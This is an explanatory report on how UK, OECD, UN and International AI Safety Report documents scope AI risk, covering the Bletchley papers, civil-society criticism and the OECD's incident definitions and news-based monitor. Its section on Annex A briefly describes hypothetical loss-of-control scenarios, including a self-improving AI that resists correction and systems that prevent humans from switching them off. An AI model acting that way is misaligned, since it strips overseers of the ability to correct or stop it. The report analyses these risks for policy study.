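# How UK, OECD, UN and International AI Safety Report documents set the scope of AI risk

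## The documents and what "scope" means in them

Between 2023 and 2026, several official bodies published assessments of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what harm may result from it. They wrote for ministers, diplomats and regulators, most of whom cannot test advanced AI systems themselves and rely on such reports to understand the technology. Each assessment covers only part of the subject. Its scope is which AI systems, harms, benefits and policy questions it covers, and over what time span.

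In order of publication, the documents are:

- October 2023: the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Eight outside experts commented on it. The UK government (2023) offered it as background for the talks and said that it did not represent policy.
- May 2024: the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and one of its expert groups had discussed earlier versions in 2022. The paper supplies definitions for a common system of reporting harm from AI. The OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents it wants to address.
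- May 2024 and January 2025: the interim and first full editions of the International AI Safety Report, a series that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the writing team. The interim edition came out for the AI summit in Seoul and the full one for the summit in Paris. Neither recommends policy.
- September 2024: the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose United Nations profile lists 39 members from 33 countries. This one does advise on policy. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a policy database, credits its seven recommendations with inspiring states that adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, the same month.
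- November 2024: the OECD's *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, which draws on an expert group on AI futures and proposes priorities for governments.
- February 2026: the second full International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in time for the AI Impact Summit in India. The UK government commissioned it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and the UK's AI Security Institute shared the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. It makes no specific policy recommendations.
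- July 2026: the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The UN General Assembly set up this panel of 40 experts in August 2025 to inform the UN's member states, with a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

The documents are not fully independent of one another. Bengio commented on the UK paper, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

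### Why scope matters

An official assessment gives its readers a shared body of evidence. Delegates who have all read the same chapter on cyberattacks can go straight to debating what to do about them. If a risk has no chapter, each delegation has to bring its own evidence, and poorer countries may have none.

A wide scope also has a drawback, because it leaves less space for each subject. The United Nations panel's findings by domain begin with economic implications on page 33 and move on to security by page 34. Science, health, education and agriculture share about two pages. The International AI Safety Report covers fewer subjects and spends about five pages on the labour market alone.

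Those who choose a narrow scope usually justify it by saying that others are dealing with the remaining risks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, says that misinformation, bias and mass automation were best addressed through existing international and domestic processes, and that the summit should not duplicate that work. Bengio and colleagues give a similar reason for narrowing the 2026 edition, which is meant to complement broader efforts such as the UN panel. The argument is fair, but it depends on the other body taking up the subject, and nobody could check that at the time. The UN panel had published no assessment as of February 2026, and its members first met in person that April, according to its United Nations home page.

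### Six choices

Six questions bring out the scope of any of these documents.

1. Which AI systems does it cover? Leaving out a class of systems also leaves out the harms those systems cause. The Council of Europe (2024), in its commentary on its AI treaty, mentions AI in welfare payments, credit decisions and border control as uses that could end in human rights violations. Much of that software does one job only, so an assessment restricted to the most advanced chatbots would miss it.

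2. Which harms? The Bletchley summit concentrated on two. One was misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The other was loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The discussion paper for the same summit went wider and added a section on societal harms.

3. Over what time span? An assessment can count harm that has already happened, or look ahead. Bengio and colleagues take evidence published before December 2025 and consider how capabilities might develop up to 2030. The further ahead a document looks, the more it has to lean on forecasts, laboratory studies and theory.

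4. Do benefits count? The UN panel set out to give a "balanced" analysis of opportunities and risks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge benefits in healthcare, research and education, then concentrate on risks. A document that weighs both can support the conclusion that some risk is worth running, which a catalogue of dangers cannot do. Even the word "risk" varies here. In a glossary for companies, the OECD ties risk to adverse impacts, and notes that the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, allows for good consequences as well as bad ones.

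5. Do military uses count? It is easy to mistake a chapter on weapons for a yes. A terrorist who gets help from a chatbot in making a pathogen is a case of misuse, and most of these documents deal with that. An army that uses AI to select targets is another matter. In the main text of the UK paper, military systems come up as something an AI might gain control over, and the armed forces' own use of AI gets no discussion.

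6. Does it recommend policy? The Advisory Body's report does so openly. Elsewhere the line is less clean than the disclaimers suggest. The UK paper concludes that more research is necessary, which is itself a modest piece of advice. The UN panel writes that safe use of AI in education and mental health "requires dedicated investments and policies". And a document that recommends nothing can still direct attention, since it determines which dangers a minister reads about.

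### Narrow, general-purpose and frontier AI

Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of tasks. The standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A narrow system can still be important. The United Nations panel reports that AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, which over 3 million researchers use.

General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks. For example, Alpaca, a 2023 language model that anyone could download, could answer questions and draft text on many subjects, though less well than the leading systems of the time. In 2023, the UK used the term "frontier AI" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. At the time, these included OpenAI's GPT-4.

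Alpaca also shows that a scope limited to frontier models can exclude less capable models that have fewer safeguards. Its developers trained it on answers from an OpenAI model, but the UK government notes that it lacked that model's safety features.

Which models count as "frontier" also changes over time. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were giving GPT-5 as an example of a language system, and GPT-4 had fallen behind the frontier although nobody had altered it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that in July 2023 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that keeps existing models out of regulation. He was responding to an industry group whose definition required a model to exceed everything then available. The UK wording, "match or exceed", at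 least covers the best models already on the market, so his objection applies more strongly to the industry group's definition.

The documents also draw the line between narrow and general-purpose AI in different places. In 2023 the UK government left out AlphaFold and DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, because they could not perform a wide enough variety of tasks. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed both AlphaFold 3 and DALL·E 3 as general-purpose. New technology partly explains the change for AlphaFold. Version 3 is a newer system that handles many kinds of molecule, and Bengio and colleagues count such models as general-purpose because people can adapt them to other tasks, such as designing small ring-shaped proteins. DALL·E 3 is the same version in both documents, so only its classification changed.

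### The OECD definition of an AI system

Many official bodies decide what counts as AI by starting from the OECD's definition of an "AI system", which OECD countries revised in November 2023. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that they defined "AI system" because "AI" alone was too hard to pin down for policy. They define it as a machine-based system that, for an explicit or implicit objective, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence a physical or virtual environment. Systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they keep adapting after deployment.

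The definition distinguishes AI from other software mainly by the word "infers". The Council of Europe contrasts AI with simpler software that automatically carries out rules written entirely by people. Inference does not require machine learning. Engineers gave the chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game, which were enough for it to make legal moves, but it found good moves by reasoning ahead, which the OECD treats as part of its intelligence. "Implicit" objectives matter for language models, which learn to imitate human text, because the engineers may not know what aims the training data contain. The 2023 revision also dropped a requirement that humans define the objectives and added "content" to the list of outputs.

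If a system keeps adapting after deployment, a safety assurance given at release may no longer hold a year later.

The Council of Europe adopted the definition for its treaty, partly for its quality and partly to align terms across legal systems. The OECD says that the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and the guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) all adopt the definition, refer to it or depart from it only slightly. The UN panel's 2026 wording is also similar. The UK used a different definition for the Bletchley summit, whose glossary follows an earlier British white paper in defining AI as software that is "adaptable" and "autonomous".

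Two bodies can share this definition of AI and still assess almost entirely different things, because it covers both spam filters and GPT-4. The OECD acknowledges in its explanation that there is no clear line between AI and other software, and that users may need further criteria to narrow the definition for a particular context.

### Three kinds of omission

"The report leaves out X" can mean three things, and the UK paper of 2023 contains an example of each.

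The paper excludes powerful narrow systems by rule and explains why, so a reader can examine the rule and disagree with it. The exclusion may not be complete. AlphaFold is on the excluded list, but the pages on biological risk discuss AlphaFold2 because a chatbot can make such specialised tools easier to use.

The UK government's paper treats some other subjects only briefly. The government states that it focuses on "only a few societal harms" and does not mean to downplay the rest. Labour market disruption gets two paragraphs, which is too little to cite as an assessment of what AI will do to jobs.

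The paper's main text mentions carbon emissions as an example of a cost that companies push onto society, but not the electricity or water that AI itself consumes. It acknowledges in general terms that it omits many risks, but doesn't name this one. Unnamed omissions like this are the hardest to interpret, because the text alone doesn't show whether the writers judged the subject minor, ran out of room or never thought of it.

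The distinction matters for a topic such as AI's environmental impact, which has no chapter in either the UK paper of 2023 or the International AI Safety Report of 2026. The UK paper gives no reason. In a footnote to the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues state that the 2025 edition addressed environmental impacts, along with bias, privacy and copyright, and that the new edition, which has a narrower focus, does not.

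## The UK's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI

The UK government published several documents for the Bletchley summit in September and October 2023. They are easy to mistake for one another because they share a definition of frontier AI, but each has its own scope:

| Document | AI systems | Harms | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit introduction (25 September) | Frontier AI and some dangerous narrow AI | Misuse and loss of control | Current models and the next ones |
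| Discussion paper (25 October) | Frontier AI | Societal harms, misuse and loss of control | Current capabilities and likely improvements |
| Annex A to the discussion paper (25 October) | Frontier AI | Any that might grow or emerge as AI advances | The future, with scenarios for 2030 |

A criticism of the summit's agenda may not apply to the discussion paper. For example, the government kept bias off the summit's main agenda but gave it a section in the paper.

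### The definition of frontier AI

The UK government's "match or exceed" definition of frontier AI has no numerical threshold for computing power, training cost or test scores. In October 2023 the government gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, and said that future frontier systems might use a different technology.

The UK's definition of frontier AI has no fixed threshold, so a model can stop qualifying within months. GPT-3.5 would probably have qualified in late 2022, but GPT-4 overtook it the following spring. The UK government reports that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median.

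Even the UK government's own scientists seem to have doubted that any model fully met the discussion paper's definition of frontier AI. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote the paper's annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which adopted the same definition and took it to cover the large models of the day. But GO-Science later writes in the annex that future systems will need better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI".

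Infosecurity Magazine traces the term "frontier AI" to an OpenAI white paper of July 2023. Some press coverage of the summit used the industry group's stricter definition. Tech Monitor, for example, described frontier models as larger or more powerful than any then available, and gave the unreleased GPT-5 as a likely example. Delegates would have discussed only models that were not yet available if the summit had used that definition.

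In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) objected, much as their colleague Andrew Strait did, that "a moving horizon" makes a poor target for regulation. They are right about regulation, since a company needs to know whether a rule applies to its product. A looser definition is adequate for a two-day meeting, and the UK government acknowledged at the time that it was still working out where the frontier lay. The definition is a bigger problem for people who read the paper years later, because its findings about "frontier AI" concern models that are no longer at the frontier.

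### The Summit introduction

The UK government's introduction to the summit, published five weeks before the event, defined AI safety broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental. They could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world. The definition would cover the harm caused by a hiring program that rejects women.

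The agenda was much narrower. The government chose misuse and loss of control because it thought these harms were most likely to arise at the frontier, where capabilities were growing fast and were hard to predict. Under misuse it listed biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems. It also wanted to limit the meeting to around 100 people to keep the discussion focused.

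Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, told a UK parliamentary committee that he considered bias, electoral interference and misinformation to be safety risks.

For misinformation, bias and mass automation, which it left to other processes, the government named four international ones:

- the OECD
- the Global Partnership on AI, whose 29 partners had committed themselves to the OECD's principles for AI
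- the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights
- the Hiroshima AI Process, run by the G7 group of large advanced economies.

At home, it pointed to its own white paper on AI regulation.

The introduction does not match these processes to particular harms. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), issued on the last day of the summit, does so for some harms. The Hiroshima process had projects on disinformation and elections, and the Council of Europe's treaty would deal with human rights and democracy. The summary's section on current risks names no process for mass automation. The UK's domestic response was also weak at the time. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes".

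A diagram shows which AI systems the summit would consider:

- Frontier AI, such as the latest language models, is in scope.
- Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, is in scope.
- Low-risk narrow systems are out of scope.
- Sub-frontier foundation models are out of scope. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks, and the sub-frontier ones are less capable than the best.

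The government included some narrow AI in its scope because it could not know whether the riskiest future systems would be narrow or general. It also thought that a general system might use narrow ones as tools.

The diagram includes narrow systems based on how dangerous they are, but general models based on how they rank against their competitors. A general model that is a year behind the best is therefore excluded even if it is dangerous. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because their safety features are relatively cheap to remove, as the UK government notes in the discussion paper.

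The diagram also has no obvious place for software with unremarkable abilities that does harm because of how an organisation uses it. A program that scores loan applications cannot design a virus or break into a power station, but it can hurt thousands of people if a bank relies on it and it scores them unfairly. Since it has no dangerous capability, it presumably counts as low-risk. Davies and Birtwistle had warned about this kind of case two weeks before the introduction appeared, arguing that risk depends heavily on where and how people deploy a system and does not simply grow with technical capability.

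### The discussion paper

The discussion paper, which the UK government wrote for the summit, covers more kinds of harm than the Summit introduction but fewer kinds of AI. It reprints the summit's diagram, which includes bioengineering models, but excludes powerful narrow systems from its own scope. Software for designing proteins could therefore be on the summit's agenda but outside the scope of the paper.

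The section on societal harms takes up all three subjects that the introduction had left to others:

- Information. A chatbot might recommend a toxic substance as medicine, or show children material meant for adults. AI answers in search engines may also draw readers away from the news organisations that debunk false stories. The government cites research by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that 30% of UK adults who go online are unsure whether information is true or do not think about it.
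- Jobs. Studies suggested that IT, finance and law were the most exposed to disruption from the AI of the day. The government thought it possible that new jobs would roughly offset the lost ones, as they did before 1980.
- Bias. Developers generally cannot fix bias by deleting race and gender from the training data, because models can infer them from names and locations. The government was most concerned about recruitment, lending and healthcare.

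The government also describes discrimination by a biased model as "a kind of alignment problem", because the model is behaving in ways that its developers did not intend. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour consistent with human intentions, and failure to achieve it is also central to the worry about loss of control. The connection complicates the summit's agenda, because on this view the summit took up one result of misalignment and left another, discrimination, to the Council of Europe. But discrimination is not always a failure of alignment in this sense, since a lender may know that its model is biased and go on using it.

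The government puts falsehoods that spread without harmful intent under societal harms and deliberate disinformation under misuse. The Summit introduction included misuse on the agenda but excluded misinformation, so it is unclear whether the agenda covered propaganda campaigns that use AI.

The evidence is uneven across the three headings. Bias in existing systems was already well documented. The government reports that experts disagreed about the size of the risk from biological weapons, and that studies had not yet tested whether a chatbot helps more than an ordinary web search. It says that models at the time gave hackers limited help. It calls catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", but includes it because many experts thought that such a loss could be permanent.

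The paper departs from its own rule on narrow AI in several places, most clearly in the pages on biological risk, which discuss AlphaFold2 and the protein-design tool RFDiffusion. Such narrow tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions. They could also help people engineer biological agents with a chosen combination of properties. Their developers often released them openly, which made safeguards difficult. The government included these tools because a chatbot can make them easier to use. That is a good reason, and it shows why the rule was hard to keep, since an assessment of only one system will underestimate a danger that comes from two working together.

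The section on loss of control also uses examples from outside the paper's scope. The government cites recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients in the United States, to show that organisations already hand decisions to misaligned systems. Most such software is narrow. The government uses the harm it has done as evidence of what more general systems might do later, but assessing that harm in its own right is outside the paper's scope.

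The government also excludes the image generator DALL·E 3 from the paper's scope. However, it uses pictures from the earlier DALL·E 2 to illustrate how fast AI is improving, and it discusses deepfakes at some length as a tool of disinformation.

### Annex A and future risks

Annex A covers a narrower period than the main paper, concentrating on risks that may emerge as frontier AI develops. GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts for it between April and September 2023. Annex A accepts that reducing today's risks is very important, but does not discuss them in detail because other publications do. It lists some of these, including reports from Parliament, the International Monetary Fund, the Alan Turing Institute and the OECD. The Summit introduction made a similar argument, but referred mainly to processes that were still under way. Annex A's version is stronger because readers can check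 what the listed reports cover.

GO-Science expects future risks to include more severe versions of current ones, such as fraud, disinformation and biased decisions, so measures that work against those harms now are likely to be good preparation. It adds that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

The annex corrects the main paper in two other respects. GO-Science mentions that AI's growing energy needs could affect the environment, and lists energy use among the subjects that needed more consideration than it gave them. The main paper does not acknowledge this omission. GO-Science also writes that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, not from the number of tasks on which it can match a human. It gives this as its reason for not organising the annex around artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly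 meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. The same reasoning also counts against excluding a powerful system merely because it is narrow.

GO-Science writes that "there is insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that is misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled, but adds that "many experts see this as highly unlikely." For the threat to become real, AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and prevent humans from switching them off. The annex gives weapons and financial systems as examples of these critical systems.

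Quoting the first sentence without the second is a mistake. Scientists' inability to rule out an outcome is little evidence of how likely it is, but it can justify some attention when the possible harm is extreme. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, made this case in a speech on 26 October. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he told his audience not to lose sleep over existential risk for the moment, but thought the consequences serious enough to put it on the summit's agenda.

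GO-Science describes three ways in which a catastrophe might come about:

- A self-improving system pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and resists correction.
- One company gains such a lead that its model controls several key systems, which then fail.
- People come to depend irreversibly on systems that they do not fully understand.

Only the first of these requires an AI that resists human control. A bank or an electricity grid could become dangerously dependent on software that has no aims of its own.

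The annex also contains five scenarios for 2030, which cover a wider range of harms than its discussion of existential risk. In "AI disrupts the workforce", the leading systems are relatively narrow and many users consider them technically safe, but unemployment and poverty rise and the public turns against AI. In another scenario, criminals use cloned voices and faces for large-scale fraud. In a third, AI disappoints its investors, while inaccurate systems and deliberate misuse still harm some people. The remaining two involve much more capable AI: autonomous agents that anyone can download, and a company's product that seems to be AGI.

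GO-Science intended the scenarios as a way for policymakers to test their own ideas, not as predictions, so it left out new government interventions and deliberately included no largely benign future. The fact that all five scenarios are difficult is therefore not evidence that a good future is unlikely.

### How the summit widened the agenda

On 1 November, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration first recognises significant risks from the AI that people encounter in housing, employment, education, health and justice. It then lists human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content as "critically important" issues. It discusses frontier AI, and narrow AI with harmful capabilities, only after that.

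The declaration's commitments are narrower than its opening. The countries welcomed existing international efforts on everyday harms and affirmed that these issues were urgent. They agreed on an agenda for frontier AI, which was to identify shared safety risks, build scientific understanding of them and develop policies in response. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. At the same summit, they backed the scientific report that became the International AI Safety Report. A government wanting to work on welfare algorithms could cite the declaration in support, but the declaration contains no plan for that work.

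The discussions also went beyond the original agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries of eight roundtables held on the first day. One roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute, covered the integration of frontier AI into society, including crime, elections and inequality. Its summary describes the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This applies "existential", the strongest term in the debate about loss of control, to harms that the Summit introduction had assigned elsewhere.

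The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, used the term in its usual sense. Its summary repeats GO-Science's sentence about insufficient evidence almost word for word, but omits the remark that many experts think the threat highly unlikely. Instead, it states that current models pose no existential risk and that it is unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to substantially escape human control.

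These summaries record what participants discussed, and the UK did not present them as policy. The UK government's overall summary reports that participants disagreed about which risks should come first. They saw misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing, but also wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency. Military use came up only in a passing reference to a separate international summit held that February.

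All four roundtables on risk were about frontier AI. Delegates discussed chatbots that spread false claims about elections, but programs that score loan applications were outside the scope.

### The objections from civil society

Criticism of the scope began before the government had published it in full. On 7 September, Davies and Birtwistle divided the harms of AI into four groups: accidents, misuse, supply-chain harms and structural harms. Supply-chain harms come from making AI, and include poor working conditions and environmental damage. Structural harms include the concentration of economic power in a few companies. Davies and Birtwistle wanted all four to count as safety, much as food and medicine safety covers more than the worst disasters. They argued that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would leave every existing AI system out of international governance.

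The Summit introduction did not meet this request. It covers misuse and also loss of control, which could be classed as an extreme kind of accident. It does not mention supply-chain harms, even among the subjects it leaves to other processes.

After the introduction came out, Michael Birtwistle told Tech Monitor that he was concerned that the government had narrowed the summit's remit to frontier AI. He argued that governments do not always have to choose between hypothetical and existing risks, because testing models before release can help with both. The responsible department replied that it would examine other risks with civil society groups at events before the summit, but that the risks from frontier models would remain the focus because of their severity.

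The largest protest was an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. Cantwell-Corn (2023) describes in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* how his organisation, Connected by Data, coordinated it with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC). More than 100 organisations and individuals signed, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation. The letter, which the TUC published in full, calls the summit "a closed door event" and says it focuses too much on remote existential risks. It contrasts these with harms people already suffer: losing a job because of an algorithm, unfair profiling for a loan, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing methods. It also objects that the companies building frontier AI were helping to shape the rules for it.

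The letter is too sweeping about the harms on the agenda. Half of the summit's focus was misuse, which includes cyberattacks, and these can be discussed without speculating about human extinction. By the time the letter came out, the UK government had also published a discussion paper with a section on bias in recruitment and lending. The summit programme it released on 16 October already included the roundtable on AI and society, so the letter cannot have widened the agenda in that way, although the criticism in September may have contributed.

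The criticism is much stronger on which AI systems the government left out. Police forces, banks and employers had been using narrow software for years to make the kinds of decision the letter describes. Neither the diagram nor the discussion paper properly covers such software. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group made this point most directly, arguing that British public bodies were already using AI and automated decision-making in ways that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale".

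The complaint about who could attend is partly right. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees includes critics such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, so the government did not exclude civil society entirely. The letter's description of involvement as "selective and limited" is more accurate than Burke's claim that the government had excluded critical voices. Critics who attended could also raise subjects beyond the agenda. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned ministers and company executives about the power of a handful of firms.

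The government told its critics that the summit complemented work elsewhere. It repeated this four days before the letter in a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, which cited "a vast amount of work" on other risks in international forums and within individual countries. The government also promised that the summit would discuss election disruption, bias, crime and online safety.

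The answer is a reasonable defence of a two-day meeting, which could not cover every harm from AI. But it does not justify excluding existing general models simply because better ones had appeared.

The UK government heard similar concerns at the 24 events it held before the summit. It reports that participants broadly agreed with its choice of frontier risks but raised others that were not exclusive to the frontier, including deepfakes, discrimination, job losses and autonomous weapons. In response, it promised that its new AI Safety Institute would look at social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as threats to cyber and biological security. But the institute's job was to test new types of AI, so its work offered little to people denied loans by older, simpler programs.

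## OECD definitions of AI incidents and hazards

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (May 2024), the OECD starts from harm and asks whether an AI system contributed to it. The system must meet the OECD's definition of AI, but it can be old, cheap and good at only one task. This scope includes software that scores loan applications, which had no clear place in the UK's documents for the Bletchley summit.

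### The terms

The OECD defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which developing or using one or more AI systems, or a malfunction in them, "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. A serious AI incident involves a graver form of the same harms:

| Type of harm | What it includes | When it is serious |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Health | Injury to one person or a group, including psychological harm | Death or serious harm to health |
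| (b) Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation; some countries count financial and electoral systems | The disruption is serious and irreversible |
| (c) Rights | Violations of human rights, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; also hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation | The violation or breach is serious |
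| (d) Property, communities or the environment | Also financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation | The harm is serious |

The OECD defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. It based this definition on how the UN's disaster risk office and the Red Cross define "disaster".

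An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. Near misses count as hazards. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

These definitions are broader than they may seem. They include development, so a company can cause an incident before it releases anything, for instance by training a model in breach of copyright. "Use" includes deliberate misuse and purposes the developer never intended. The wording on infrastructure, however, is oddly strict. Disruption counts as serious only if it is also irreversible, so a two-day blackout that engineers fully repair would qualify only because of the deaths or losses it caused.

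The OECD leaves it to each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the software ranks some heart attacks too low. The flaw is a hazard even if nobody has noticed it, because it could plausibly lead to an injury. If a nurse sees a patient with chest pain at the bottom of the list and moves him to the top, this is a near miss, which is still a hazard. It is presumably a serious hazard, since an untreated heart attack can kill.

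The next week, another nurse trusts the ranking, and the patient waits for three hours and suffers lasting damage to her heart. This is an AI incident, and almost certainly a serious one. It counts even though the nurse played a part, because the definition includes indirect causes.

If forty hospitals use the same software and hundreds of patients have come to harm, these cases together are a serious incident. The OECD chose "series of events" partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. But the number of victims alone does not make it a disaster. If the harm occurred over two years and the hospitals kept working, no community came close to being unable to cope. It might be a disaster if the software failed everywhere during an epidemic and emergency care broke down across a whole region.

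The software is the same at every stage, and so are its capabilities.

### Narrow systems and violations of rights

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* explains incident reporting with cases that mostly involve software that was never near the frontier of AI. A technology company scrapped a hiring tool that discriminated against women. A healthcare system favoured White patients over Black patients because it treated past spending as a measure of medical need. An Atlanta man spent ten days in jail after a faulty facial recognition match linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana.

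An assessment limited to frontier models excludes these three systems. The OECD's definition includes all three and does not require physical injury. The man in Atlanta was not hurt, but his wrongful imprisonment is plainly a matter of rights.

There is some evidence that harm depends more on how people deploy AI than on defects in the model. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's database. Harm occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. This ordinary mistake became serious because nobody checked the alert before the police responded. The coders agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong in each incident,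 so Jiao and colleagues treat this part of their findings as provisional.

The definitions cover advanced AI too. The OECD explicitly includes harm from interactions between AI agents. Nor do the definitions exempt armed forces.

### How the monitor finds incidents

Since 2023 the OECD has run a public database of cases, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It relies on news reports, which software processes every day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

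1. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event. The OECD retrieves the events that have AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately. If most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event takes theirs.
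4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a summary and adds details such as the country, the industry and the type of harm. It works from three articles in different outlets, chosen by how highly the outlets rank in their own countries.
5. The same model compares the event with similar ones already in the database, and merges any that match.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026. Its methodology page gives two different averages for new cases, 10 a day and 30 a day. The higher figure seems more accurate, because the total has grown by roughly 24 a day since mid-September, when it was about 17,629.

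According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the OECD's monthly count of incidents, excluding hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months. The AI Incident Database, an independent project whose human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025, about as many as the OECD's method finds in a month.

The OECD does not verify the many reports its monitor collects, and the labels can be wrong even by its own definitions. One story, which the monitor classed as an incident on 1 December 2026, combined cyberattacks in Canada with a test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated network. The generated explanation describes the test as "realized harm", although the network was not real. The Canadian attacks also seem to have a separate entry. Another entry from that day, about parents suing Google over AI in schools, treats the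 harm they allege as having happened.

### What the count misses

Most harm probably never reaches the news. When it launched the monitor, the OECD called media reports "only the tip of the iceberg". In the hospital example, the nurse who corrected the ranking would not have contacted a journalist, and the hospital might settle quietly with the injured patient. Surveys can find some of these cases. Stanford HAI ran one with the consultancy McKinsey, using the OECD's definition. In it, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, the same share as in 2024, although both databases grew sharply. But among the affected organisations, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

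Slow harm is also hard to see in the news. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. This suits a crash or a leak, but not a welfare algorithm whose bias shows up only when statisticians compare years of decisions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic or widespread harms.

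The OECD's monitor covers news in several languages, which gives it an advantage over the AI Incident Database, but it still misses incidents that no newspaper reported. In countries with few reporters, the stories that do appear may not be the most important ones. For example, two Egyptian entries from 1 December concern a faked picture of an actress and an imitation of a singer's voice. *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of 1,901 incidents, also warns that reliance on the media over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies. A ranking of countries or firms by number of incidents would therefore partly reflect how closely the press watches them.

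Even a complete list of news stories would often not explain what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. The recorded cause was "distributional bias", which gives an engineer little to act on. Developers have much better information about their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse it unless developers share it.

Trends are even harder to measure. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on three things: how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. Suppose newspapers report 100 injuries from chatbots one year and 200 the next. If use has doubled, the risk per use is unchanged, and if use has tripled, the risk has fallen by a third. If newspapers have become more interested in such injuries, there may be no more of them than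 before.

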